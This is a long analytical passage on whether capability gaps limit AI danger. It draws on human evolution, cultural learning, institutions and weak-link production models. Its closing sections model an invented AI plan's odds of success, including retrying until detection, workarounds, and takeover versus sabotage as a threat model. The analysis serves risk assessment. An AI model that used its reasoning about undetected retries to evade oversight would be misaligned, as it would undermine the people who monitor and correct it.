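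A third explanation is that humans came to dominate mainly because large numbers of people who are not close relatives cooperate. Kim Hill and colleagues (2014) studied two hunter-gatherer peoples, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, and estimated that a man in these societies might watch about 300 other men making tools during his life, while a male chimpanzee might interact with only about 20 other males. Cooperation alone is not enough, because ants cooperate in enormous colonies and have never controlled what happens to mammals.

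These explanations overlap. Pinker gives cooperation an important role, and Boyd and his co-authors accept that humans reason better than other animals. A large network of friendly strangers is also a large number of people to copy, so the Ache and Hadza figures fit culture as well as cooperation. The explanations do lead to different predictions, though:

- If individual reasoning matters most, humans should beat apes at physical problems from an early age, and clever people should cope in places new to them.
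- If copying matters most, clever strangers should fail where local people thrive, people should use methods they cannot explain, and small isolated groups should lose skills.
- If cooperation matters most, human power should grow with the number of people who can work together, even when individuals know and understand no more than before.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich test the prediction about strangers against the expedition of the British explorer John Franklin, who sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with 128 men. Ice trapped his ships near King William Island, and everyone died, although Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and left in good health.

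The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men, because many were ill by the time they went ashore, and more than a hundred of them needed food at the same time in a place where Inuit hunted in much smaller groups. Still, they had brains like those of the Inuit and strong reasons to work out how to live there, but they did not manage it.

People also use methods they cannot explain. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and resting it before they bake it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who reasoned from what she could observe might drop the other steps. Skipping them can cause poisoning that takes years to show. Henrich points out that in this case, copying the whole process faithfully is safer than working out for oneself which steps are needed.

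In a laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), students adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each student passed results to the next in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but students at the end understood how the wheel worked no better than those at the start. Because the wheel had so few parts to adjust, trial and error could produce much of the improvement. It might help much less with a bow or a boat.

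### Toddlers against apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction about physical problems most directly. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities, and understanding tools and causes. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or use a gesture to locate a reward.

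On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, and both kinds of ape scored roughly half that or less. On a task that involved using a stick to get something out of reach, the chimpanzees scored 74% and the children 23%.

Herrmann and her co-authors concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which appear early and let children absorb their group's knowledge. If individual reasoning were the main difference between humans and chimpanzees, the children in the study should have outperformed the chimpanzees on physical tasks as well as social ones.

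Frans de Waal and colleagues (2008) objected that the apes and children were tested under different conditions. A human always ran the social tasks, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children also had a parent with them. These differences could well have lowered the apes' social scores, but they do not explain why the children were no better at the physical tasks.

The children in Herrmann's experiment were two and a half, with years of mental growth ahead of them. Human adults would beat chimpanzees at most of the physical tasks, but they have also had decades of teaching, so testing them would not separate reasoning from culture. The experiment shows that children's lead in social skills comes first, but it does not rule out a later lead in reasoning.

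*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich's work, puts the gap in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". It argues that people learn nearly all the clever things they do, such as counting to a hundred, by copying others. Generations of Romans used clumsy numerals without inventing better ones, although they were no less intelligent than people today.

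Chimpanzees who grow up among people do not become much like people. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to use a spoon and a cup and obeyed many spoken requests, but she never learned to speak. The boy began to imitate her food calls. Gua lived among people but could take in only a little of their culture, so individual humans must differ from chimpanzees in some way, even if mainly in their ability to learn from others.

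### Can a group forget how to do things?

If people depend on copying, a group's size should affect how much it knows. A large group is more likely to include someone who learned a difficult skill well, and everyone else can then copy that person.

Derex and colleagues (2013) used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Players saw demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead, which was fairly simple, and a fishing net, which took many steps in the right order. They then played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, making one of the two items each round and earning more for better work. Between rounds, they could see how well the others had done and study a method they wanted to copy. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

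Other experiments have not always found that larger groups do better. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) had people build paper aeroplanes and found no benefit from having more people to copy. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found that larger groups could hold back progress in paper aeroplanes, perhaps because people had too much information to take in at once. Group size seems to help when a skill is hard to copy and people can tell whose version is best. Results from a game with 16 players also may not apply to a society of thousands.

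Tasmania is the best-known and most disputed real case. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found bone tools from earlier periods but none from the last few thousand years, and Tasmanians seem to have stopped eating fish with scales. They had fewer kinds of tools than mainland peoples.

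Henrich (2004) argued that isolation had made the population too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a few do better than their teacher. With N people learning, the average skill changes in each generation by:

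change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with the number of learners, N, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well. The skill holds steady when the two cancel, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 times β, a group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill. If α is 9 times β, it needs about 4,500, so a population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

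Dwight Read (2006) answered that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the environment and the risk of going hungry than on the number of people. Ian Gilligan has suggested that the bone tools were for making fitted clothes, which people needed less after the ice age ended. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticised the wider theory, partly because its model assumes that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. Henrich and others replied that versions of the model with weaker assumptions give similar results.

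The Pacific islands are a better comparison because there are more of them. Kline and Boyd (2010) looked at fishing tools in ten island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Ten societies is still a small sample, and researchers studying hunter-gatherers elsewhere often find that the environment matters more than population size.

The Tasmanian evidence is too ambiguous to settle much. Nobody has good population figures for the time when the bone tools disappeared, and people can give up a tool because it is no longer useful. The dispute also has no bearing on the intelligence of Tasmanians, who had lived there for tens of thousands of years. Stronger evidence for the role of culture comes from what happens to outsiders and what young children are good at.

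### A long time without dominance

The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so the species had no farms, cities or writing for about 96% of its existence.

Changes in the brain cannot easily explain why humans came to dominate so late. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) compared the insides of fossil skulls and found that brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago. Brain shape kept changing and reached its modern form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Human power has grown enormously since the last ice age, but some researchers think brains have become slightly smaller over that time, and others find no clear change.

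In *Better without AI*, David Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter quotes the passage under Gareth McCaughan's forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Chapman probably exaggerates, because humans had fire and spears long before they had farms, and most extinctions of large animals happened before farming began. Cardini notes that the world at that time may have had only half as many people as London does now.

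Human power seems to have risen at least twice, first when hunters spread across the world and again with farming and then industry. The first rise overlaps with the last changes in the brain's shape, which could support the explanation based on individual reasoning. The brain did not change in a similar way before the second rise, so the cultural explanation fits that rise much better.

The delay has other possible explanations, however. Even very clever individuals need time to build up knowledge, so a slow start does not prove that they were poor reasoners. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate was too dry and unstable for farming, and farming did begin independently in several places after the climate settled. If they are right, people may have had the necessary abilities long before they could use them fully. A lack of dominance so far would then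 be weak evidence that a species, or an AI system, lacked the abilities for it.

### Do cleverer animals usually win?

McCaughan's own objection is that humans are a sample of one. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but they do not control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. He knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a place controls it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants have not in any sense defeated gnats.

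McCaughan concludes that humans differ in kind from other animals in some way, and that being on the human side of that divide matters more than being somewhat cleverer. He leaves open whether another divide might separate humans from future AI systems. Setting aside how much anyone can learn from a single case, his examples count against the simple rule that more intelligence brings control. They count less against a threshold rule, in which intelligence brings little power until it is enough to support culture, and a great deal afterwards.

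Grace doubts that individual intelligence made humans powerful. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries that earlier people shared and saved, and from banks, markets and other arrangements for dealing with strangers.

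If so, an AI system as clever as one person would not have the power of humanity. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She also argues that geniuses today live much like everyone else, and that people with high IQs earn only moderately more than average.

Her comparison of people within one society is weaker than her comparison of Alice with Bob. Nearly everyone today has enough intelligence to learn a language, hold a job and use what others have invented. Differences above that level may matter little even if reaching it matters enormously. A chimpanzee in modern America would get almost nothing from the surrounding technology because it could not learn to use most of it.

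Grace does not think her point makes AI harmless. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But she notes that Bob's power also depends on what society lets him do. An AI system without legal rights, money or a trusted position might know everything Bob knows and still be able to do less.

### What each explanation makes necessary

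If individual reasoning made humans powerful, then to dominate other species, a mind must understand cause and effect well enough to invent new plans faster than its opponents can adapt. An AI system that could not do this would lack the ability that human dominance depended on, however much it had read. If Marcus is right that current systems lack reliable models of the world, that gap would protect people quite well.

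If cumulative culture explains human dominance, a mind can be a mediocre inventor as long as it learns accurately from others, judges whom to learn from, and keeps what it has learned long enough to pass it on or build on it. An AI system's weakness in original reasoning would then be less reassuring, because the system could use what people have already worked out. Forgetting the lessons of one task before starting the next would be a more serious limitation, unless those lessons were stored elsewhere, which AI systems' ability to copy what they learn might allow.

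If humans came to dominate through cooperation, then to dominate in the same way a mind has to get others to work with it, keep its agreements and notice when others cheat. This is the only explanation under which an AI system's weakness could depend partly on other people, who can refuse to trust it or give it a position.

None of these explanations requires anyone to be good at percentages or to hold more than a few items in mind. The anthropologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge argue that a modest improvement in working memory helped make modern thinking possible, but even if they are right, a capacity of about four items was enough.

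Humans were never far behind their rivals in any ability these explanations require, except that they may have been far behind ants at cooperation. Humans are therefore a good example of a species that became dominant despite weaknesses that mattered little for dominance, but not of one that became dominant while lacking an ability it needed. A capability gap in an AI system could be either kind of weakness.

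## How did people with these limits build institutions that outperform them?

A hunter can succeed despite misjudging percentages, but a bank, a hospital or a navy depends directly on things people do badly, such as remembering thousands of figures, judging small risks and noticing that a favourite belief is wrong. Institutions are therefore a better comparison for AI than human power over animals, because people did the work despite lacking abilities it required.

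### Paper and counting

Most people struggle to multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, because they have to work out 47 × 6 = 282, remember that while they work out 47 × 80 = 3,760, and then add the two to get 4,042. On paper, the same working memory is enough, because they deal with only a few digits at a time and the page holds the rest. The notation also helps because a digit's position shows its size, so anyone who knows the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 can multiply numbers of any length by repeating the same steps.

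Written work also lets other people find mistakes. Merchants in medieval Italy developed double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk enters every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits should equal total credits. If the clerk writes 450 instead of 540 on one side, the totals differ by 90, and someone looks for the error. But the totals still match if the clerk enters the same wrong amount on both sides.

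Formal statistics can replace intuition in a similar way. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but no doctor could tell from experience whether the drugs also saved lives, since some patients died while taking them and some died without them.

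The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two such drugs. Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Doctors did not need better intuitions about risk to learn that the drugs were killing patients, because the trial counted the deaths in each group.

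### Bringing a ship into port

Some jobs require several people because too much has to happen at once. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how navigation teams on US Navy ships do one such job. One person usually navigates when the ship is far from land. According to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*, the calculations may be more than any individual can handle when a ship enters port.

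Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten people brought a helicopter carrier through San Diego harbour. About every three minutes, the team went through these steps:

1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks and read the compass bearing of each.
2. They called the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud.
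3. A plotter drew the three bearings as lines on a chart. The ship was inside the small triangle where the lines crossed.
4. Another sailor measured the depth of the water.

The navigator and an assistant supervised and advised on steering. No one knew everything that was happening. The sailors taking bearings had to find a landmark and read a number at the right moment, but did not have to work out where the ship was.

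Seifert and Hutchins found that ship navigation teams made a surprising number of errors but caught nearly all of them. Their plotting method exposes some errors. Two lines would be enough to locate the ship, but the plotter draws three, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle they form bigger.

It also helps that sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting them, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. In one case, a ship was west of its harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, which left no time for the return trip. A more experienced sailor saw what he was doing and explained why it would not work.

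Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes. This takes up someone who could have been helping with the work.

One ship's crew reorganised its work without anyone designing the new arrangement. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the ship's gyrocompass, an important navigational instrument, failed as the ship entered harbour. Without it, the crew had to add several numbers to correct each bearing. After some chaotic attempts, they settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic, and Hutchins argues that they were using it before any of them understood it.

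Seifert and Hutchins watched working crews but did not compare them with people navigating alone in the same waters. According to *Piloting*, a chapter of a standard navigation manual, civilian navigators often take and plot the bearings themselves, and manage by leaving out steps. So one person can bring some ships into port. The naval team shows that people who have narrow jobs and make frequent mistakes can together do a fuller version of the task, at a pace that probably none of them could keep up alone.

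### Do groups reason better?

The sailors divided up a task they already knew how to do. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) studied whether a group can also solve a problem that defeats most of its members. They used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

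The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people pick A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

Only 9% of the students who worked alone got the answer right, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six did. Good students persuading the rest cannot easily explain this. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle, the chance that a group of six contains at least one of them is:

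1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 43%

So even if every group had adopted the right answer whenever a member knew it, probably fewer than half would have succeeded. Some groups seem to have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Later experiments also found large gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups succeeded, and another in which 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did. The groups in the second experiment may only have needed to recognise a right answer when they heard it, because if 20% of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five will include a solver about two-thirds of the time.

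Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. They used the Wason results to support this view in *Reasoning as a social competence*. Someone making a case looks for evidence in its favour and overlooks the problems. That is a bad way to think alone, but it can work well in a group, where people who disagree will look for the problems.

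Argument may not be essential, though. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned about as much. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to people pooling information and seeing what their choices earned. Mercier and Sperber's claim about evolution is also harder to test than their claim that criticism from others improves reasoning.

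If they are right about criticism, discussion should help least when everyone in a group leans the same way, because people who don't doubt a conclusion have little reason to check the argument for it. Massolo and colleagues tested something close to this with 239 students in Argentina, who judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments (81% correct compared with 68%) but worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One of these invalid arguments had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some actresses are famous women, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises.

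Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, also gave students arguments about abortion, and 92% of the students supported abortion rights. Groups still outperformed individuals overall, but their answers tended to follow the majority. Even on factual arguments, when only one member had been right beforehand, the group was right just 27% of the time.

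### Ants, people and a maze

Moshman himself later noted that groups can be less rational than their members. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. Ants and people had to move an odd-shaped load through narrow openings in mazes built to suit each species. According to Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants*, the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26, and the ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or 80.

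Ants moving a load did much better in large groups than alone. A large group kept moving the load in one direction for longer, which worked as a short-term memory and helped the ants avoid repeating mistakes.

The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* compares groups of people with groups of ants. People who could not talk or gesture did worse in groups than alone, and the slowest of these groups did worse than the best groups of ants. Groups that could talk freely did only about as well as their average member. The researchers think people went along with the consensus instead of trusting plans they had thought through, so the groups tried the obvious routes first.

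Even so, one person found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did. In the maze, everyone pulled on the same load and could see much the same thing, so human groups had little to divide up. Someone with a good plan for the maze may also be unable to prove it before the group tries it, whereas a student who understands the Wason task can explain why the 7 matters. The ant study is good evidence that adding people does not automatically make a group smarter, but it is weaker evidence about institutions, which have records and specialised jobs.

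### What voting can and cannot fix

Groups can also combine judgments without discussion. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

Suppose that 101 judges must answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. Adding up the probabilities of every such result gives:

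P(majority is right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose them. A majority vote of three such judges would be right about 65% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 75%. A group of 101 is excellent, even though each judge in it is mediocre.

Now suppose that all 101 judges believe the same witness, who is right 60% of the time. They always vote unanimously, and they are right 60% of the time, no more often than one judge who believed that witness would be.

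Real groups usually fall in between. If all the judges follow the witness in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79% of the time. A million judges would raise this only to 80%. Once a group is fairly large, it gains much more from a second witness than from more members, and the same would apply to a group of identical AI systems.

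Condorcet's result also implies that if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. Only about 15% of students answered the Linda problem correctly, so a vote among 101 of them would almost certainly go the wrong way. A vote among the doctors who took the Harvard quiz would have chosen 95%, which was also wrong. Voting cancels out errors that point in different directions, but cognitive biases push most people in the same direction. Argument at least gives the few who are right a chance to change the result.

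### The weapons Iraq did not have

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and was making more of them in mobile laboratories. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Inspectors then searched the country for more than a year and found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor the laboratories.

Analysts from different agencies had reviewed the claim about the laboratories, and it seemed to have more than one source. But a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) found that nearly all the information came from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany with the code name Curveball. American agencies got it second-hand from German intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of the other sources as a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report. In 2011,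 Curveball said publicly that he had made his story up.

The agencies' agreement therefore added little confirmation, because they trusted the same source. The analysts also expected Iraq to hide banned weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. When United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no banned weapons, many analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

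The US Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) called this a "collective presumption" and found that the agencies had not used their own formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the other side. Among those who did object, State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they did not similarly challenge the claim about biological weapons.

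The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though some members thought it had defined pressure too narrowly. If pressure did matter, it was another influence that many analysts shared. Either way, more reviewers with the same sources and expectations would probably not have helped.

### Workarounds rather than cures

The people inside these institutions still have most of the weaknesses that the institutions make up for. Doctors did about as badly on the Harvard question in 2014 as in 1978, even though medicine relied far more on statistics by then. Working in groups may slightly improve individuals' reasoning. On the factual arguments, Massolo and Traversi's students averaged 71% working alone, 78% in groups, and 76% working alone again. But the gain between the first and last rounds was not statistically significant, and the arguments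 were the same each time, so some students may have remembered their group's answers.

Medical researchers found a way to limit the effect of their bias toward good results without removing the bias itself. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported that the treatment helped. Of 25 published later, only 2 did. Around 2000, researchers had begun to register in advance which result would count as success, which made it harder to pick the best-looking one afterwards. They presumably still hoped for good news, since it is hard to see why they would have become so much less biased in a few years. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because newer treatments also had to improve on better existing care.

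These workarounds took many people and a long time. The heart-drug trial needed almost 1,500 patients, and several centuries separate double-entry bookkeeping from the registration of medical trials. The workarounds also depended on records, because people can't check a bearing or a prediction unless someone wrote it down.

People also had to be able to survive their mistakes. A navigation team that misreads a bearing can take another in three minutes. Doctors prescribed the heart drugs for years before the trial, and patients died, but the profession survived and changed its practice. The agencies that were wrong about Iraq also changed their procedures after the invasion. People with the same weaknesses would find it much harder to succeed at a task that allowed only one attempt, or one they had to do without keeping records.

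## When does one weak ability stop a whole undertaking?

Humans became dominant despite their uneven abilities, so unevenness does not rule out dominance. But people who cite the human case as a warning about AI usually want a stronger conclusion, such as that uneven minds tend to win or that weaknesses rarely matter.

### What one uneven species can show

A fact is evidence for a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the second term on the right here:

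odds of dominance, knowing a species is uneven = odds before × P(uneven | dominant) / P(uneven | not dominant)

Humans have uneven abilities, but so does every other species. Pigeons, for example, can learn to sort images of tumours but have never started a fire. If all species are uneven, the probability of being uneven is 1 for dominant species and for all others, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. Someone who gave a species a one-in-a-million chance of becoming dominant should not change that estimate after learning that it is uneven.

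An AI system's uneven abilities are not a reason to feel safe, but uneven human abilities are also not a reason to think that uneven systems will probably win.

The ratio is far from one for traits that humans have and other species lack, such as highly developed cumulative culture. But humans are also the only living apes with chins, so counting species cannot separate the traits that made humans powerful from those that merely accompanied them. This is one reason McCaughan's complaint about a sample of one matters.

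The calculation also covers only whether abilities are uneven, not how uneven they are. The degree could still matter if Karpathy is right that language models are much more uneven than people, but nobody seems to have measured unevenness across species on a common scale.

Another problem with learning from the human case is that the people studying it belong to the species that won. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the same problem for the question of how hard it is for human-level intelligence to evolve. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

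The same reasoning applies to dominance. If only dominant species write about their dominance, every author on the subject will belong to a dominant species, whether uneven but clever species become dominant on 900 of every 1,000 planets where they appear or on only 1 of every 1,000.

Philosophers disagree about how much such effects should weaken the evidence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist, which here would favour the 900 planets. Shulman and Bostrom note that this assumption supports easy evolution almost before anyone looks at the evidence, which some people find objectionable. On other views, people must look at details that the selection effect does not guarantee, such as when abilities evolved and whether they evolved more than once.

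Humans became dominant with uneven abilities, which proves that a species can do so, even if selection effects influence which cases we observe. How abilities combine in a task is a more useful guide than the human case to whether a particular weakness would stop a particular system.

### Adding, multiplying and the weakest link

In a decathlon, athletes earn points in ten events and the highest total wins, so a poor 1,500-metre runner can make up the points in the long jump. Strengths offset weaknesses when abilities add together in this way.

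Many tasks are less forgiving. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this example to introduce a model in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. If capital is ignored, a firm with n tasks produces on average:

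expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Here B is what each worker would produce if everyone did every task perfectly, and q is the share of its value that the product keeps, on average, after a worker does a task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty or always lowers the value by 5%. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that extra workers cannot make up for lower skill, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

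An even stricter rule is that the whole undertaking can do no better than its weakest part. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy in this way. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another, is below one. If it is one half, for example, and two tasks matter equally, then:

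output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose the economy manages 10 units of the first task and 1 of the second, so output is about 0.91. Raising the first task from 10 to 1,000 increases output only to 0.999, and no further increase can bring it above 1. If the first task stays at 10, raising the second from 1 to 2 increases output to 1.67.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, criticise the common method of predicting which jobs AI will replace by adding up the risk to each task. If task qualities multiply, they argue, this method overstates job losses, because the losses depend on where the bottlenecks are, not on the average risk. They also note that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. Performance on a bottleneck task can therefore improve without the worker becoming more talented, and an AI system that can do most of a plan easily might likewise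 put its spare effort into the hard part.

### A plan with ten steps

Here is an invented example. An AI system has a plan with ten steps, and the plan works only if every step does. The system succeeds at nine of the steps 99% of the time and at the other one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is:

0.99⁹ × 0.30 ≈ 27%

Now suppose that the system finds a workaround for the weak step that succeeds 90% of the time. The chance rises to 0.99⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 82%. The other rules for combining abilities would give these results:

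| How the ten steps combine | Weak step at 30% | Weak step at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92% | 98% |
| Multiplication | 27% | 82% |
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% |

Until the system found the workaround, someone who looked only at the weak step would correctly expect the plan to fail, even though the system's average ability would suggest success. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise the plan's chance of success only from 27% to 30%.

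The calculation so far gives the system one try at each step, but a burglar who does not know the code to a safe can keep guessing until an alarm goes off. Let p be the chance that a try at the weak step succeeds, and d the chance that someone notices a failure and ends the plan. After a failure that nobody notices, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − d), the system is back where it started. Its chance of eventually succeeding, S, is therefore:

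S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 30%, the results for the weak step and for the whole plan are:

| Chance that a failure ends the plan (d) | Weak step succeeds | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 27% |

If failures have no consequences, the weakness only delays the system, which needs a little over three tries on average. If every failure ends the plan, the weakness has its full effect. Even a 10% chance that a failure ends the plan would lower the plan's chance of success from 91% to 74%, and opponents who actively look for failures would make each one more likely to end the plan.

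Retrying helps this much only if the result of each try is independent of the others. A system might succeed 30% of the time because the step is easy for it in 30% of situations and impossible in the rest. A second try would then have the same result as the first, and the plan would work 27% of the time even if nobody was watching.

### Do real tasks work like this?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how often AI agents finish tasks of different lengths, based on how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the early data fitted well with the assumption that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

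One would expect that pattern if tasks consist of many steps and failing at any of them ruins the whole. Ord took it as a sign that agents recovered poorly from their mistakes. People in the same data did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate at twelve hours was more than 20%. They may have been better at fixing earlier errors, although a mixture of skilled and unskilled people would produce a similar curve.

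Support for the rule has since weakened. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord now thinks an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the curves cannot establish this either, because mixing easy and hard tasks makes the risk appear to fall even when it is constant within each task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and reports that success often falls faster than multiplication predicts. One model completed 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22% of those. The study's explanation is that one error makes others more likely. But the ten models together did better than multiplication predicts, completing 76% of short tasks and about 50% of the long ones, rather than about a third. Multiplication seems to give a reasonable first estimate that can be much too high or much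 too low.

Zhao also cites METR's finding that when the same agent attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task is therefore quite likely to fail on a retry. This makes the invented plan's 91% look optimistic for an agent that repeats the same approach, so it matters more whether the agent can find a different one.

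### When a gap protects people

Each way of rescuing the ten-step plan corresponds to a way in which a capability gap can fail to protect anyone. A gap protects people only if all of these are true:

1. **The ability is needed.** If the plan can do without the step, its 30% drops out of the multiplication.
2. **There is no workaround.** A good substitute turns the 30% into 90%.
3. **Failure is costly.** If the system can fail and try again without consequences, it will often get there in the end.

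Whether an ability is needed depends on the goal. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do a great deal of damage. Someone might use an AI system that was superb at software and poor at everything else to hack the financial system. A takeover would probably require many more abilities than sabotage, because the AI systems would have to stay in control afterwards, which means keeping power stations and supply chains running or replacing them.

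Failure also has to harm the whole undertaking, not just one attempt. If five independent plans each have a 27% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. But if the first failure leads people to shut down the other four, the chance stays close to 27%.

Even a gap that meets all the conditions only reduces the danger. Nobody would board an aircraft that had a 27% chance of crashing.

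By this test, humans' weakness at intuitive statistics gives anyone else little protection from them. Hunters did not need percentages, doctors used controlled trials to work around the weakness, and medicine continued despite their earlier mistakes.

The weakness did hold people back for a long time, however. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years without learning from experience alone that it rarely helped. A weak ability can block one kind of achievement for centuries, then stop mattering once somebody invents a way around it. AI systems would not have to wait for most of these inventions, since people have already made them and written them down.

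### A good engineer and a bad strategist

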